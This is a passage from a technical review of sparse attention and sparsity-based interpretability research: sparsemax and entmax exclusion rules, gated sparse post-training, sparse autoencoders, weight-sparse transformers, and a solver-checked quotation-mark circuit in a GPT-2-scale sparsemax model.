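More recently, researchers have looked for small circuits instead of important words. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing language models to use as few connections between tokens as possible. They published the paper in December 2025, and the figures here come from the later revised version.

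Each head keeps its softmax instead of using sparsemax, but gets a gate for every pair of tokens, which is open with probability sigmoid(q·k). An open gate leaves the pair's softmax weight unchanged, and a closed gate sets it to zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss at or below a target. An automatically adjusted multiplier reduces the pressure to close gates when the loss is above the target and increases it otherwise.

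A zero from a gate is weaker evidence that a token has no effect than a zero from sparsemax. A closed gate removes the token's value, but the token's score still counts in the softmax's denominator, so its key still lowers the other tokens' weights. However, the gated weights don't have to sum to 1, so a head can close all its gates and contribute nothing.

| Model | Text length | Loss before | Target loss | Connections left |
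|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the target, so they lost a little accuracy. Sparsemax couldn't remove as many connections from GPT-2. With 64 tokens, each head has 2,080 pairs in which a token can attend to itself or an earlier one. Sparsemax must give weight to at least one token for each of the 64 queries, so at least 64 pairs, or 3.1 per cent, always keep some weight.

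Draye and colleagues then measured circuits, the small sets of components that account for a behaviour, with a method called activation patching:

1. They took a prompt that the model answers correctly and a similar, corrupted prompt that leads to a wrong answer.
2. They replaced one component's activity on the correct prompt with its activity on the corrupted one, and recorded how much the preference for the right answer fell.
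3. They ranked all components by this effect, kept only the highest-ranked and froze the rest.
4. They counted how many they had to keep to recover 90 per cent of the original preference.

To copy the next letter of a repeated sequence, the sparse GPT-2 model needed 9 heads, while the original needed 61. Other tasks included working out which of two people a sentence refers to and completing the documentation of a function. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

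The drop in connections follows partly from the method, since a connection with a closed gate can't belong to a circuit. The drop in heads is better evidence of a simpler mechanism, because the training penalised connections and not heads. The test shows that the kept components are sufficient, but not that all of them are necessary. The circuits were found in the fine-tuned models, and the original models may solve the same tasks differently.

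In a second analysis, Draye and colleagues traced how features affect one another. Features are recurring patterns of activity that an analyst can often label, such as one for words about size. They extracted features from GPT-2's MLPs and identified which attention heads carry each effect from one feature to the next. Accounting for 90 per cent of an effect took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens in the sparse model than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The analysis also took minutes instead of hours, because the program could skip pairs with closed gates, which can't carry any effect.

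In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take these results to suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. Draye co-wrote the survey, so this isn't an independent assessment. They also describe how an earlier attempt at built-in interpretability went wrong. SoLU, an activation function for MLPs, shrinks all but the strongest neurons in a layer to encourage each neuron to specialise in one concept. The models kept other information in the weak neurons, and layer normalisation later amplified it.

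Normalisation can't restore a contribution in this way when its weight is exactly zero. But a model can still send the information through another head or position, much as Meister and colleagues suspected their classifiers did. Draye and colleagues found circuits with fewer heads, which is some evidence that their models didn't do this on a large scale.

### Sparsemax over concepts instead of tokens

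An attention head's weights refer to positions, and the vector at each position mixes many things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them by rebuilding the vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of concepts. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sparsemax to select those entries. The vector provides the query, each concept provides a key and a value, and the weighted sum of the values is the reconstruction.

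Other sparse autoencoders need a penalty that discourages active concepts, or a fixed number k of concepts to keep. Here sparsemax sets the number of active concepts for each input, and training only minimises the reconstruction error. The dictionary for CLIP, a model that links images and text, had 49,152 concepts. An average of 24 were active per sample on ImageNet, a large image collection.

To test the concepts, Wang and colleagues rebuilt CLIP's image vectors from only the concepts most often active for each class. They then measured how many ImageNet pictures CLIP still classified correctly:

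| Autoencoder | One concept per class | 50 concepts per class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design, ReLU | 3.1% | 34.9% |
| Attention design, ReLU | 3.9% | 36.3% |
| Standard design, sparsemax | 7.9% | 55.3% |
| Attention design, sparsemax | 10.9% | 59.9% |

CLIP's original vectors gave 67.3 per cent. Most of the improvement over the ReLU version came from sparsemax rather than the attention design. But with 50 concepts, the advantage over the best alternative was small: that method, which keeps a fixed number of concepts per batch of images, reached 58.5 per cent.

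Wang and colleagues also rebuilt vectors from inside GPT-2 small. With 12,288 concepts, the normalised squared error on web text was 0.004, compared with 0.010 for an autoencoder that keeps the 32 highest-scoring concepts. With 6,144 concepts the errors were 0.038 and 0.059, and with 3,072 they were 0.005 and 0.014. These jumps are hard to explain by the number of concepts alone, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

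The sparsemax autoencoder averaged 0.35 on a score for how consistently a concept responds to one kind of image, and the ReLU autoencoder averaged 0.16. But the ReLU autoencoder did better on three of five other measures in the same tests, including the share of the variation it failed to reproduce (0.098 against 0.129). Some sparsemax concepts were unclear or nearly duplicates. One grouped short-sleeved shirts of similar colours, and a single picture had separate concepts for a baby, a cute girl and a girl playing.

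A zero here proves only that a concept adds nothing to the reconstruction of one vector. The original model may still use that concept, because the autoencoder learns its dictionary separately and its reconstructions aren't perfect. The number of nonzero weights, which Wang and colleagues treat as a measure of the input's complexity, also depends on the input vector's length. By their formula, doubling the length doubles every score, which has the same effect on sparsemax as halving the temperature. Of two vectors that point in the same direction, the longer one therefore never gets more concepts and often gets fewer.

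## What the query and key weights determine under sparsemax

An attention pattern describes what a head does on one text. The head's query and key weights are the same for every text, so conclusions drawn from them can apply to texts that nobody has run through the model.

The simplest case is a model with one attention layer and no MLP. Leave out position information and layer normalisation for now. Each token's vector is then its embedding, a learned list of numbers that depends only on which token it is. If e_q is the embedding of the token that supplies the query and e_k that of the token that supplies the key, their score in every text is

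e_qᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) e_k / √d_k

Elhage and colleagues compute this for all pairs of vocabulary items, leaving out the constant √d_k. The result is a score table with a row for each query token and a column for each key token. A second table, built from the output-value matrix, gives the effect of each attended token on the prediction of each possible next token. From the two tables, they found, for example, that attending from "K" back to "Israel" makes "nes" more likely, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

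With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) notes that in this kind of model, the score table has the same limit on its rank as the query-key matrix. If that limit is 64, about 6.4 million numbers determine all 2.5 billion scores, so training can't adjust each entry separately.

### Ratios under softmax, differences under sparsemax

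Elhage and colleagues warn that scores for different queries aren't comparable, and that there is no obviously right way to normalise them. One reason is that adding a constant to all of one query's scores doesn't change the attention weights. Differences between scores for the same query avoid this problem.

Under softmax, the difference between two tokens' scores fixes the ratio of their weights, p_a / p_b = exp(z_a − z_b), in every text that contains both. If a scores 2 above b, it gets about 7.4 times as much weight. The table doesn't give the weights, because the softmax's denominator also depends on the other tokens in the text.

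Under sparsemax, a difference in score fixes the difference in weight instead, provided that both tokens are in the support:

p_a − p_b = z_a − z_b

Under sparsemax, the ratio between two tokens' weights can depend on the other tokens in the text. Tokens that score 1.0 and 0.6 get weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on their own, but 0.5 and 0.1 if a third token scores 0.9. The ratio rises from 2.3 to 5, while the difference in weight stays at 0.4, the same as the difference in score. If only one of the two tokens has nonzero weight, the difference in weight is at most the difference in score.

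The entmax formula connects the two identities. For two tokens in the support of α-entmax,

p_a^(α−1) − p_b^(α−1) = (α − 1)(z_a − z_b)

At α = 2 this is the sparsemax identity. If we divide both sides by α − 1 and let α approach 1, the left side becomes log p_a − log p_b, which gives the softmax ratio. At α = 1.5, the square roots of the weights differ by half the difference in score.

### When one token excludes another

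Under sparsemax, if token a scores at least 1 higher than token b for a query, then b gets exactly zero weight in every text where the query can attend to a. This rule follows from the definition of sparsemax and is not a published result.

This follows from the earlier result that a token scoring 1 or more below the top gets no weight. In a text that contains a, the top score is at least z_a, so b is at least 1 below it and gets no weight, even if a gets none either.

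A lead smaller than 1 does not guarantee that b gets zero weight. If a text contains only a and b, and a leads by g < 1, then b gets a weight of (1 − g)/2. This is also the most that b can get in any text that contains a, because adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one, as Vasylenko and colleagues prove. Their proof also covers softmax, where the corresponding limit is 1/(1 + exp(g)).

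| Lead of a over b | Highest possible sparsemax weight of b | Highest possible softmax weight of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 |

At a lead of 5, the softmax limit for each trailing token is close to zero, but many such tokens can together receive most of the weight. Suppose a text has one top token and 10,000 others that each score 5 lower. Softmax gives each of the others 1/148 of the top token's weight. Together they get 67 times its weight, or 98.5 per cent of the total, whereas sparsemax gives them all zero weight.

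In a model like GPT-2, every token can attend to itself, so the query token's score for itself is always among the scores being compared. A token that scores at least 1 below it gets no weight from that query in any text. An analyst can find all such tokens by comparing that one entry in the query token's row of scores with the rest. If every text begins with the same start marker, any token that scores at least 1 below the marker also gets no weight. The weights can therefore be used to show that a head gives no weight to a whole class of words.

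### The gap grows as entmax approaches softmax

The same argument works for any α above 1, with the wider gap that entmax needs for a zero. Token a excludes b if

z_a − z_b ≥ 1/(α − 1)

How often a trained head meets this condition depends on how far apart its scores are. For a rough idea, suppose the scores in a row are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the chance that one randomly chosen token excludes another:

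| α | Lead needed | Chance that a excludes b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (sparsemax) | 1 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 7.9% |
| 1.25 | 4 | 0.23% |
| 1.1 | 10 | less than one in a trillion |

The required lead grows without limit as α approaches 1, and no finite lead is enough for softmax. Heads that learn their own α can therefore differ greatly in how many tokens an analyst can exclude. In the translation model of Correia and colleagues, the head that joined word pieces had α = 1.91, so a lead of 1.1 would exclude a token. Their question-mark head had α = 1.05 and would need a lead of 20.

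### Getting weight depends on the whole text

A single entry can be enough to prove that b gets zero weight when a is present, but the whole table is usually not enough to prove that b gets weight. This is because sparsemax gives weight to a token only if the combined lead of the higher-scoring tokens over it is below 1, and that sum includes every higher-scoring token in the text. The top-scoring token of a row is an exception, since it gets weight wherever it appears.

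Consider two rows of a score table with invented numbers:

| Query | "keep" | "bear" | "lake" | "the" | The query token itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| "at" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

For the query "in", the head never attends to "the", which scores 1.2 below "in" itself. The key "keep" scores 1.1 above "in" and so excludes it, but neither "keep" nor "bear" alone excludes "lake", because they score only 0.8 and 0.5 above it. For the query "at", "the" scores only 0.8 below "at", so it can get weight, and it gets 0.1 if the text contains only those two words.

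These are the weights that the query "in" assigns in five short texts:

| Tokens in the text | Sparsemax weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| keep, in | 1, 0 | 0.750, 0.250 |
| keep, lake, in | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.561, 0.252, 0.187 |
| keep, bear, lake, in | 0.65, 0.35, 0, 0 | 0.396, 0.294, 0.178, 0.132 |
| lake, in | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.574, 0.426 |
| lake, the, in | 0.65, 0, 0.35 | 0.509, 0.114, 0.377 |

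In the second text, "keep" and "lake" both have nonzero sparsemax weights, which differ by 0.8, as their scores do. In the third, "keep" and "bear" together reduce the sparsemax weight of "lake" to zero, although neither could do so alone. The ratio of the softmax weight of "keep" to that of "lake" is 2.2 in both the second and third texts. Adding "the" to the fourth text leaves the sparsemax weights of "lake" and "in" unchanged but lowers both softmax weights.

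Each occurrence of a repeated token counts separately. From "at", only "keep" outscores "lake", and it leads by 0.2, so "lake" gets weight if "keep" occurs up to four times in the text, but not if it occurs five or more times. The full condition for a token to get weight is this short only if few tokens outscore it. About 25,000 tokens outscore one in the middle of a 50,000-token row, and too many combinations of them to list have a combined lead of at least 1.

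A general guarantee is still possible for short texts. If no token in the vocabulary outscores b by more than δ, b gets nonzero weight in every text where fewer than 1/δ tokens outscore it.

Because sparsemax can exclude tokens, it also changes how to read the associations that Elhage and colleagues extract from the tables, such as "Israel … K" followed by "nes". They note in a footnote that attention to one token depends on all the others. A competing token weakens such an association under softmax but can eliminate it under sparsemax. With sparsemax, the head therefore promotes "nes" unless something else in the text excludes "Israel".

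### A score table from trained models

A real example comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer softmax models, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

In their score tables, the score hardly depends on the query token and rises by an average of 1.236 from each key number to the next. Under softmax, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number below it. If the input is one 40 and three 39s, 40 gets only about 53 per cent of the weight. That is normally enough, because the output-value matrix copies the attended numbers and the model outputs the one with the most weight.

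If sparsemax received the same scores, an average step between consecutive numbers would be enough to give the smaller one zero weight, so the head would attend only to the maximum. But individual steps may be smaller than the average, and position also affects the scores. Gross and colleagues found position-dependent score terms with an average size of 0.31, and removing them had almost no effect on accuracy. Under sparsemax, two such terms with opposite signs could reduce a lead of 1.24 to 0.62, which would give the smaller number a weight of up to 0.19 instead of zero. A model trained with sparsemax might also learn smaller leads, since a query's scores get no gradient once it puts all its weight on one token.

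Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the weights to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. They showed that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number (which supplies the query) and one other. This check took about 2^25 operations and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. Faster proofs that used more of the tables' structure gave weaker bounds, of about 70 per cent at best. When they simplified each weight matrix separately, the worst-case errors multiplied and the bound became useless.

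A sparsemax model in which every larger number excludes every smaller one would need a much shorter proof, because the third number could no longer affect the output. That would leave 2,080 pairs of a maximum and a last number, with up to four positions for the maximum, or at most 8,320 cases. This count is for a hypothetical model and assumes that all leads stay at 1 or above after adding the position terms.

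### Position and normalisation

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Write u_j for the position vector and M for W_Qᵀ W_K. Before normalisation, the lead of token a at position j over token b at position l, for a query token q at position i, is

(e_q + u_i)ᵀ M (e_a − e_b)/√d_k + (e_q + u_i)ᵀ M (u_j − u_l)/√d_k

The first term compares the two tokens, and the second compares their positions. For a to exclude b wherever they occur, the first term must be at least 1 plus the largest advantage that position can give b. Elhage and colleagues found that a few heads in one-layer models attend mainly by position, for instance to the current or previous token, and a table of vocabulary items explains little about such heads.

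Other position methods change the rule. In the NAPE models described earlier, half the heads lower a score by a fixed amount m for each token of distance. Under sparsemax, a then excludes b if a's content score minus b's, plus m times the extra distance to b, is at least 1. If m is 0.1, the latest occurrence of a word excludes all copies ten or more positions earlier. The original table applies unchanged to the other heads. With RoPE, each distance between tokens has its own score table.

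Layer normalisation causes little trouble in the first layer. Without position vectors, each vocabulary item has one embedding, so we can normalise it once and build the table from the result. With position vectors, the divisor depends on the token and its position together, so the lead no longer splits into two terms. But 50,000 tokens and GPT-2's 1,024 positions give only about 51 million combinations, so an analyst can compute any particular lead in the first layer exactly, though a table of all pairs would be far too large.

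### Later layers

In every layer, a token gets zero weight if another token's score is at least 1 higher. But in later layers the scores no longer come from a table of vocabulary items, because each token's vector depends on the rest of the text.

Elhage and colleagues expand the scores of a second attention layer into terms. In a model with 12 heads per layer and no MLPs, each vector entering the second layer is the sum of the token's embedding and 12 head outputs. A score multiplies two such sums, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms. All but one of these terms depend on what the first-layer heads attended to, as well as on the two tokens.

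Sharp attention in the first layer would make some of these terms easier to interpret. If a first-layer head always gives all its weight to the previous token, what it adds to a vector depends only on that token. If this is also the only first-layer head that affects the keys, and the query is fixed, each second-layer score is the sum of an entry for the token and an entry for the token before it. The exclusion rule applies to these sums. Induction heads use a similar arrangement to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

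MLPs make the inputs to later layers harder to describe in words. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tried to name what drives individual MLP units in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. A little over a quarter of the input that drives a unit came from tokens that the embedding groups into a category. The rest had no name in the vocabulary. Oskin measured MLP units, not attention scores, but later attention heads read from the same stream of vectors.

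Oskin's method partly avoids the problem by building a separate token table for each layer. It puts a candidate token at one position in many texts and averages the vectors that reach the layer's MLP. The method used these averages and the weights to recover 58.9 per cent of a unit's eight strongest inputs, 37 times the rate expected by chance, though it did worse than chance further down the list. A similar table for attention could estimate which tokens usually exclude others, but it couldn't prove an exclusion, because the vector in a particular text may be far from the average.

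*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, a method for analyzing heads in larger models from their weights. MAPS can measure how strongly each head performs a chosen operation or describe what a given head mainly does. In tests with 20 operations in six language models, its estimates correlated with what the heads produced when the models ran, and they identified heads that earlier studies had missed. Human judges found the descriptions plausible for most heads. Such a correlation helps find heads to study, but unlike an exclusion in the first layer, it doesn't cover every possible text.

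### The output-value matrix reads the same as before

Sparsemax changes only how scores become weights, so an analyst learns the same things from the output-value matrix as under softmax. Elhage and colleagues compute the matrix's eigenvalues to look for copying, where attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own probability. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their models mostly copy. They caution that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

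Errors such as "keep … in bay", which come from separating the two matrices, also remain. Elhage and colleagues point out that another head may already handle an association missing from one head's tables, so its absence can mislead a reader.

### Zeros in the weights

A zero attention weight applies to one query in one text, while a zero in a weight matrix applies to every text. Neither kind of zero requires the other. Under softmax, a head whose query and key matrices consist mostly of zeros still gives every token a positive weight, and a sparsemax head can give some tokens zero weight even when its matrices contain no zeros. Zeros in the matrices reduce the number of products summed in each score, which makes the score easier to trace to its causes.

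A third option is to make the activity of the MLP neurons sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at a time. They asked a language model to describe when a neuron is active and then to predict its activity from the description. The predictions were 86.6 per cent accurate, compared with 60.5 per cent for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. They also warn that sparse attention designs that save computation still leave units that respond to several unrelated things.

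Researchers working on sparse weight matrices ask whether single weights have a describable role. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested the nonzero weights of two models, one for Python code and one for simple stories. Both models had 98 to 99 per cent of their weights set to zero.

1. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's next-token predictions changed most.
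2. They gave these places to a language model, which wrote short programs to describe when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. They restored the weight only where a program applied. This had to recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance.
4. They restored it only where the program didn't apply. This could recover at most 25 per cent.
5. They rejected programs that applied to more than half of all positions, and repeated the test on new text.

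The abstract of July 2026 puts the share of weights with a single short description at 12 to 31 per cent. The detailed results depend on how strict the test is:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
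| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the most informative comparison because they share an architecture. The sparse one has more than six times the other's share of reliably described weights. The exact percentages are less certain because they changed by up to 30 points when a different language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

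One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate descriptions link different weights to numbers with one, two or three digits, a distinction that the general label "detects digits" would omit.

However, the percentages come only from MLP weights, so they don't show how readable sparse query and key matrices would be. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. An analyst would need both for query and key weights, because whether one token excludes another depends on the size of the difference between their scores.

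## A solver-checked circuit in a GPT-2-scale sparsemax model

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani combines the two uses of sparsemax by taking a circuit from a trained model and proving what it does. Somani posted this single-author preprint in May 2026 and revised it in July. Several of its results come from one training run, though the code and the records for each prompt are public.

The main result concerns a model the size of GPT-2 small, trained with sparsemax. Somani proves that a circuit with three connections chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark on 1,280 prompts. Somani first had to replace the circuit's sparsemax head with a symbolic program, so the circuit in the proof no longer has one.

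### Four properties of a circuit

Somani treats a model as a graph. The nodes are the embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output, and an edge connects one node to another that takes its output as input. A circuit keeps some edges and zero-ablates the rest, meaning it sets their contributions to zero.

The proofs concern only a few candidate next tokens. For quotation marks there are two, and the circuit's decision is the one with the higher logit (the model's score for a possible next token). The decision counts as correct even if the model would rather continue with a comma. A reference program P gives the right answer by finding the opening mark and returning its type. For a fixed list of inputs, Somani checks four properties:

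- Equivalence: the circuit's decision matches P on every input.
- Invariance: inputs that differ only in content irrelevant to the task get the same decision.
- Edge necessity: for each edge in the circuit, removing that edge alone changes the decision on at least one input.
- Final-residual robustness: the decision stays the same when every entry of the vector entering the output step changes by up to ε.

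Invariance adds little once equivalence holds. If P gives two related inputs the same answer and the circuit agrees with P on both, then the circuit gives them the same answer too.

Even if removing any single edge breaks a circuit, removing several together may leave it correct. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give an example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they also prove related properties of circuits in vision models. Their example circuit has three components, which output the bits x_2, x_1 and x_1. It combines them with an exclusive or, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x_1 cancel, so the circuit correctly returns x_2. Removing either copy of x_1 breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a correct circuit with one component. Hadad and colleagues also repeat the common criticism of zero ablation that zero may be a value the removed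 component never produces in normal use.

### The certified radius

Let r be the final vector, u_t the output weights for token t, and b_t a constant. In a model without a final normalisation step, the logit of token t is

ℓ_t = u_t·r + b_t

Suppose the circuit chooses token y. Its margin over another candidate t is m_t = ℓ_y − ℓ_t. If we add a vector η to r, the margin changes by (u_y − u_t)·η. No entry of η may be larger than ε in size, so the margin falls most when every entry has size ε and the opposite sign to the matching entry of u_y − u_t. The fall is then ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The decision is therefore safe exactly when m_t > ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁ for every other candidate t. The certified radius is the value of ε at which this first fails:

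ρ = the smallest m_t / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁ over all t other than y

For example, if r has three entries, u_y − u_t = (2, −1, 0.5), and the margin is 0.7, then the radius is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. Changing r by (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) lowers the margin by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 and produces a tie, so no larger radius would be valid.

This problem is much easier than the one Liao and colleagues solved, in which the input could change. Here the perturbation comes after the last layer, so it doesn't pass through any attention heads or MLPs before the decision, although they help determine the margin.

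### A model with 8,000 parameters

Somani first tried the method on a sparsemax model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, and the other was to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task had 128 possible inputs.

For each property, Somani gave a solver the circuit and the negation of the property, and the solver searched for values that satisfy both. Any such values are a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exist, the property holds. A three-edge circuit for quotation marks and a six-edge circuit for brackets passed all four checks, with ε = 0.01. Running the circuits on all 128 inputs would have been enough to show equivalence, so, as Somani notes, the equivalence check mainly tests whether the translation into the solver's language is correct.

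These circuits used BandNorm, a piecewise-linear replacement for layer normalisation. It limits the totals of a vector's positive and negative entries instead of dividing by the standard deviation. When Somani retrained a model with the same design, the robustness check returned "unknown" for both tasks. For 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, the allowed perturbation crossed a boundary between two linear pieces, and the verifier could handle only one piece at a time. This happened even at ε = 0.001, although no decision was found to change. A model trained without normalisation passed at every radius tested, up to 0.01.

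The sparsemax heads gave weight to an average of 1.33 positions. Softmax would have given weight to every visible token, an average of 3.5 for six-token texts, where each query can attend to between one and six tokens.

Somani then replaced the heads in the circuits with short symbolic programs that choose where to attend. The positions that a program and the original head both chose made up 69 to 88 per cent of the positions that either chose. The programs also made the solver's job smaller. The table gives the approximate number of logical statements per edge for the quotation circuits:

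| Circuit | Statements per edge | All four properties proven |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax heads, BandNorm | 113,000 | no |
| Sparsemax heads, no normalisation | 66,000 | yes |
| Programs, no normalisation | 31,000 | yes |

The first two circuits have the same five edges. Somani extracted the third separately, so only its cost per edge is comparable.

### Removing 25 normalisations

For the GPT-2-scale experiment, Somani started from the model with sparsemax and LeakyReLU, whose loss was about 0.063 higher than that of the local baseline with softmax and GELU. BandNorm alone had raised the loss by 0.184, so Somani trained with ordinary layer normalisation and removed it afterwards.

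The method comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to the original GPT-2 models. The method replaces the measured standard deviation in one normalisation step with a fixed average, fine-tunes the model until it has adapted, and then moves to the next step. Removing all the steps at once damages the model beyond repair.

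Somani fine-tuned the sparsemax model for 5,000 steps on about 1.3 billion tokens and had replaced all 25 normalisations by step 3,400. The fixed standard deviations ranged from about 0.031 in early layers to 0.303 near the output, so a single value for the whole model wouldn't have worked. The loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.0087, to 3.2056.

That increase probably understates what normalisation was worth, because the model also had 5,000 additional steps of training. Baroni and colleagues controlled for this by fine-tuning a second copy of GPT-2 small for the same number of steps with its normalisation intact:

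| GPT-2 small | Loss on OpenWebText |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.1006 |
| Fine-tuned, normalisation kept | 3.0126 |
| Fine-tuned, normalisation removed | 3.0797 |

Removal seems to help when compared with the original model, but the result is 0.067 worse than the control. Somani reports no such control, so his comparison could hide a similar harm. The harm may be smaller in his case because his model had already trained on OpenWebText, whereas OpenAI's had not. Still, the additional training seems to have had some effect. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 57.19 to 52.51, slightly below the softmax baseline's 52.98, and Somani says the longer training may be part of the reason.

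Removing normalisation also helps with analysis that doesn't involve proofs. Analysts often estimate a head's direct effect on a logit by holding the final normalisation fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that in the original GPT-2 small, the average error of this estimate was about half the average size of the effect. In the model without normalisation, the estimate is exact.

### The search for an exact circuit

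Somani next searched the normalisation-free model for sparse circuits that would make the right decision on every prompt. He discarded a pilot after finding that its 128 prompts were 16 templates repeated eight times. He then ran three rounds. In each, he selected a circuit using development prompts, tested it once on fresh prompts, and added the fresh prompts to the development set for the next round.

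| Round | Development prompts | Fresh prompts | Quotation circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the last round, the quotation circuit had 17 edges and got one prompt wrong. The bracket circuit was exact but far from sparse, with 340 edges and all 144 attention heads. It had 158 nodes, which equals the model's total count of attention heads, 12 MLPs, the embedding and the output.

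Both tasks require the same algorithm, which is to find the opening symbol and copy its type. The circuits must therefore differ because of how this model has spread the two behaviours over its components, not because one task is harder.

Even a perfect score on fresh prompts isn't a proof. A circuit that gets one prompt in 200 wrong would still pass a test of 512 random prompts about one time in 13.

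Somani then gave up on finding a sparse circuit that generalises and changed the claim. He took all 1,280 prompts from round C, half for each type of quotation mark, as the complete domain and set out to build a circuit that is exact on them. He held no prompts back, so the new circuit also had to get right the prompt that the 17-edge circuit had missed.

### Programs in place of attention heads

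The selected quotation circuit contained two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0 (the layer number followed by the head number, both counted from zero). For each head, Somani searched for a program that uses the tokens' identities and positions to choose where to attend. Such a program might select the most recent opening quotation mark.

A program head keeps the value and output matrices but has no queries, keys or scores. Once the prompt is fixed, its attention weights are constants, so its output is linear in the vectors it reads.

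Fine-tuning the whole 8,000-parameter model after the replacement restored the right decisions, but the model learned to make them without the programs. Somani then changed the training to make the model depend on each replaced head, but another head in a later layer took over the behaviour. Only the third version worked. In it, he suppressed the heads both separately and together during training, and replaced the later head as well.

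At GPT-2 scale, this third version failed to reach exact agreement in two attempts of 10,000 steps each. A corrected version reached it, but Somani found that removing both programs changed none of the full model's decisions.

To find out whether training had created this bypass, Somani went back to the model before any replacement and removed parts of it:

| Removed from the model | Correct decisions out of 1,280 |
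|---|---|
| Heads 7.11 and 9.0 | 1,256 |
| The whole selected circuit | 710 |

The bypass was there from the start. Without the two heads, the model still gets 98.1 per cent of the prompts right. When Somani installed the programs without training, the full model made 23 errors, all among the 24 prompts that the bypass doesn't cover. Fine-tuning only had to extend the bypass to the remaining 24 prompts, which was apparently easier than making the programs work.

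### Calibration with everything else frozen

Somani solved this by freezing every parameter outside the two program heads and recording a cryptographic hash of each, which would reveal any change. He then trained only parameters whose effect disappears when the heads are removed. The model without the heads is therefore exactly the same before and after training, so the training can't create a new bypass. The old bypass remains, and the model still makes 1,256 correct decisions with both heads removed.

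Somani tried three sets of trainable parameters: one output strength for each head, a separate strength for each channel, and the full value and output matrices. All three gave 1,280 correct decisions, both in the full model and in the circuit alone, so adjusting just the two head strengths was enough. He kept the third version because it had the lowest perplexity.

Perplexity on OpenWebText rose from 24.67 before the programs were inserted to 25.57 after calibration. Loss increased by 0.036, about four times the measured increase from removing all 25 normalisations. The programs only had to handle quotation marks correctly, and the original heads presumably had other functions.

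Somani had planned to require that each program head matter on its own, but removing head 9.0 changed no decision. He discloses that he dropped the requirement and argues that calibration shouldn't create a dependence that the frozen model didn't have.

### The three-edge circuit

When Somani extracted the circuit again on all 1,280 prompts, head 9.0 dropped out and three edges remained:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head 7.11 → logits

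MLP 0, in the first layer, seems to compute features of the quotation mark, and the program head then copies the mark's type to the position where the model predicts the next token. Somani points out that circuits for the same task in weight-sparse transformers have a similar structure.

The solver's original encoding took about 494 seconds to build for a single input. At that rate, 1,280 prompts would have taken a week. Somani's faster method works through the prompts one at a time:

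1. It looks up the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and the positions that the program selects.
2. It determines the sign of the input to each LeakyReLU in exact fractions, which turns the MLP into a linear map for this prompt.
3. It computes the two logits exactly and compares them with the reference program's answer.
4. It repeats the calculation with each edge removed.
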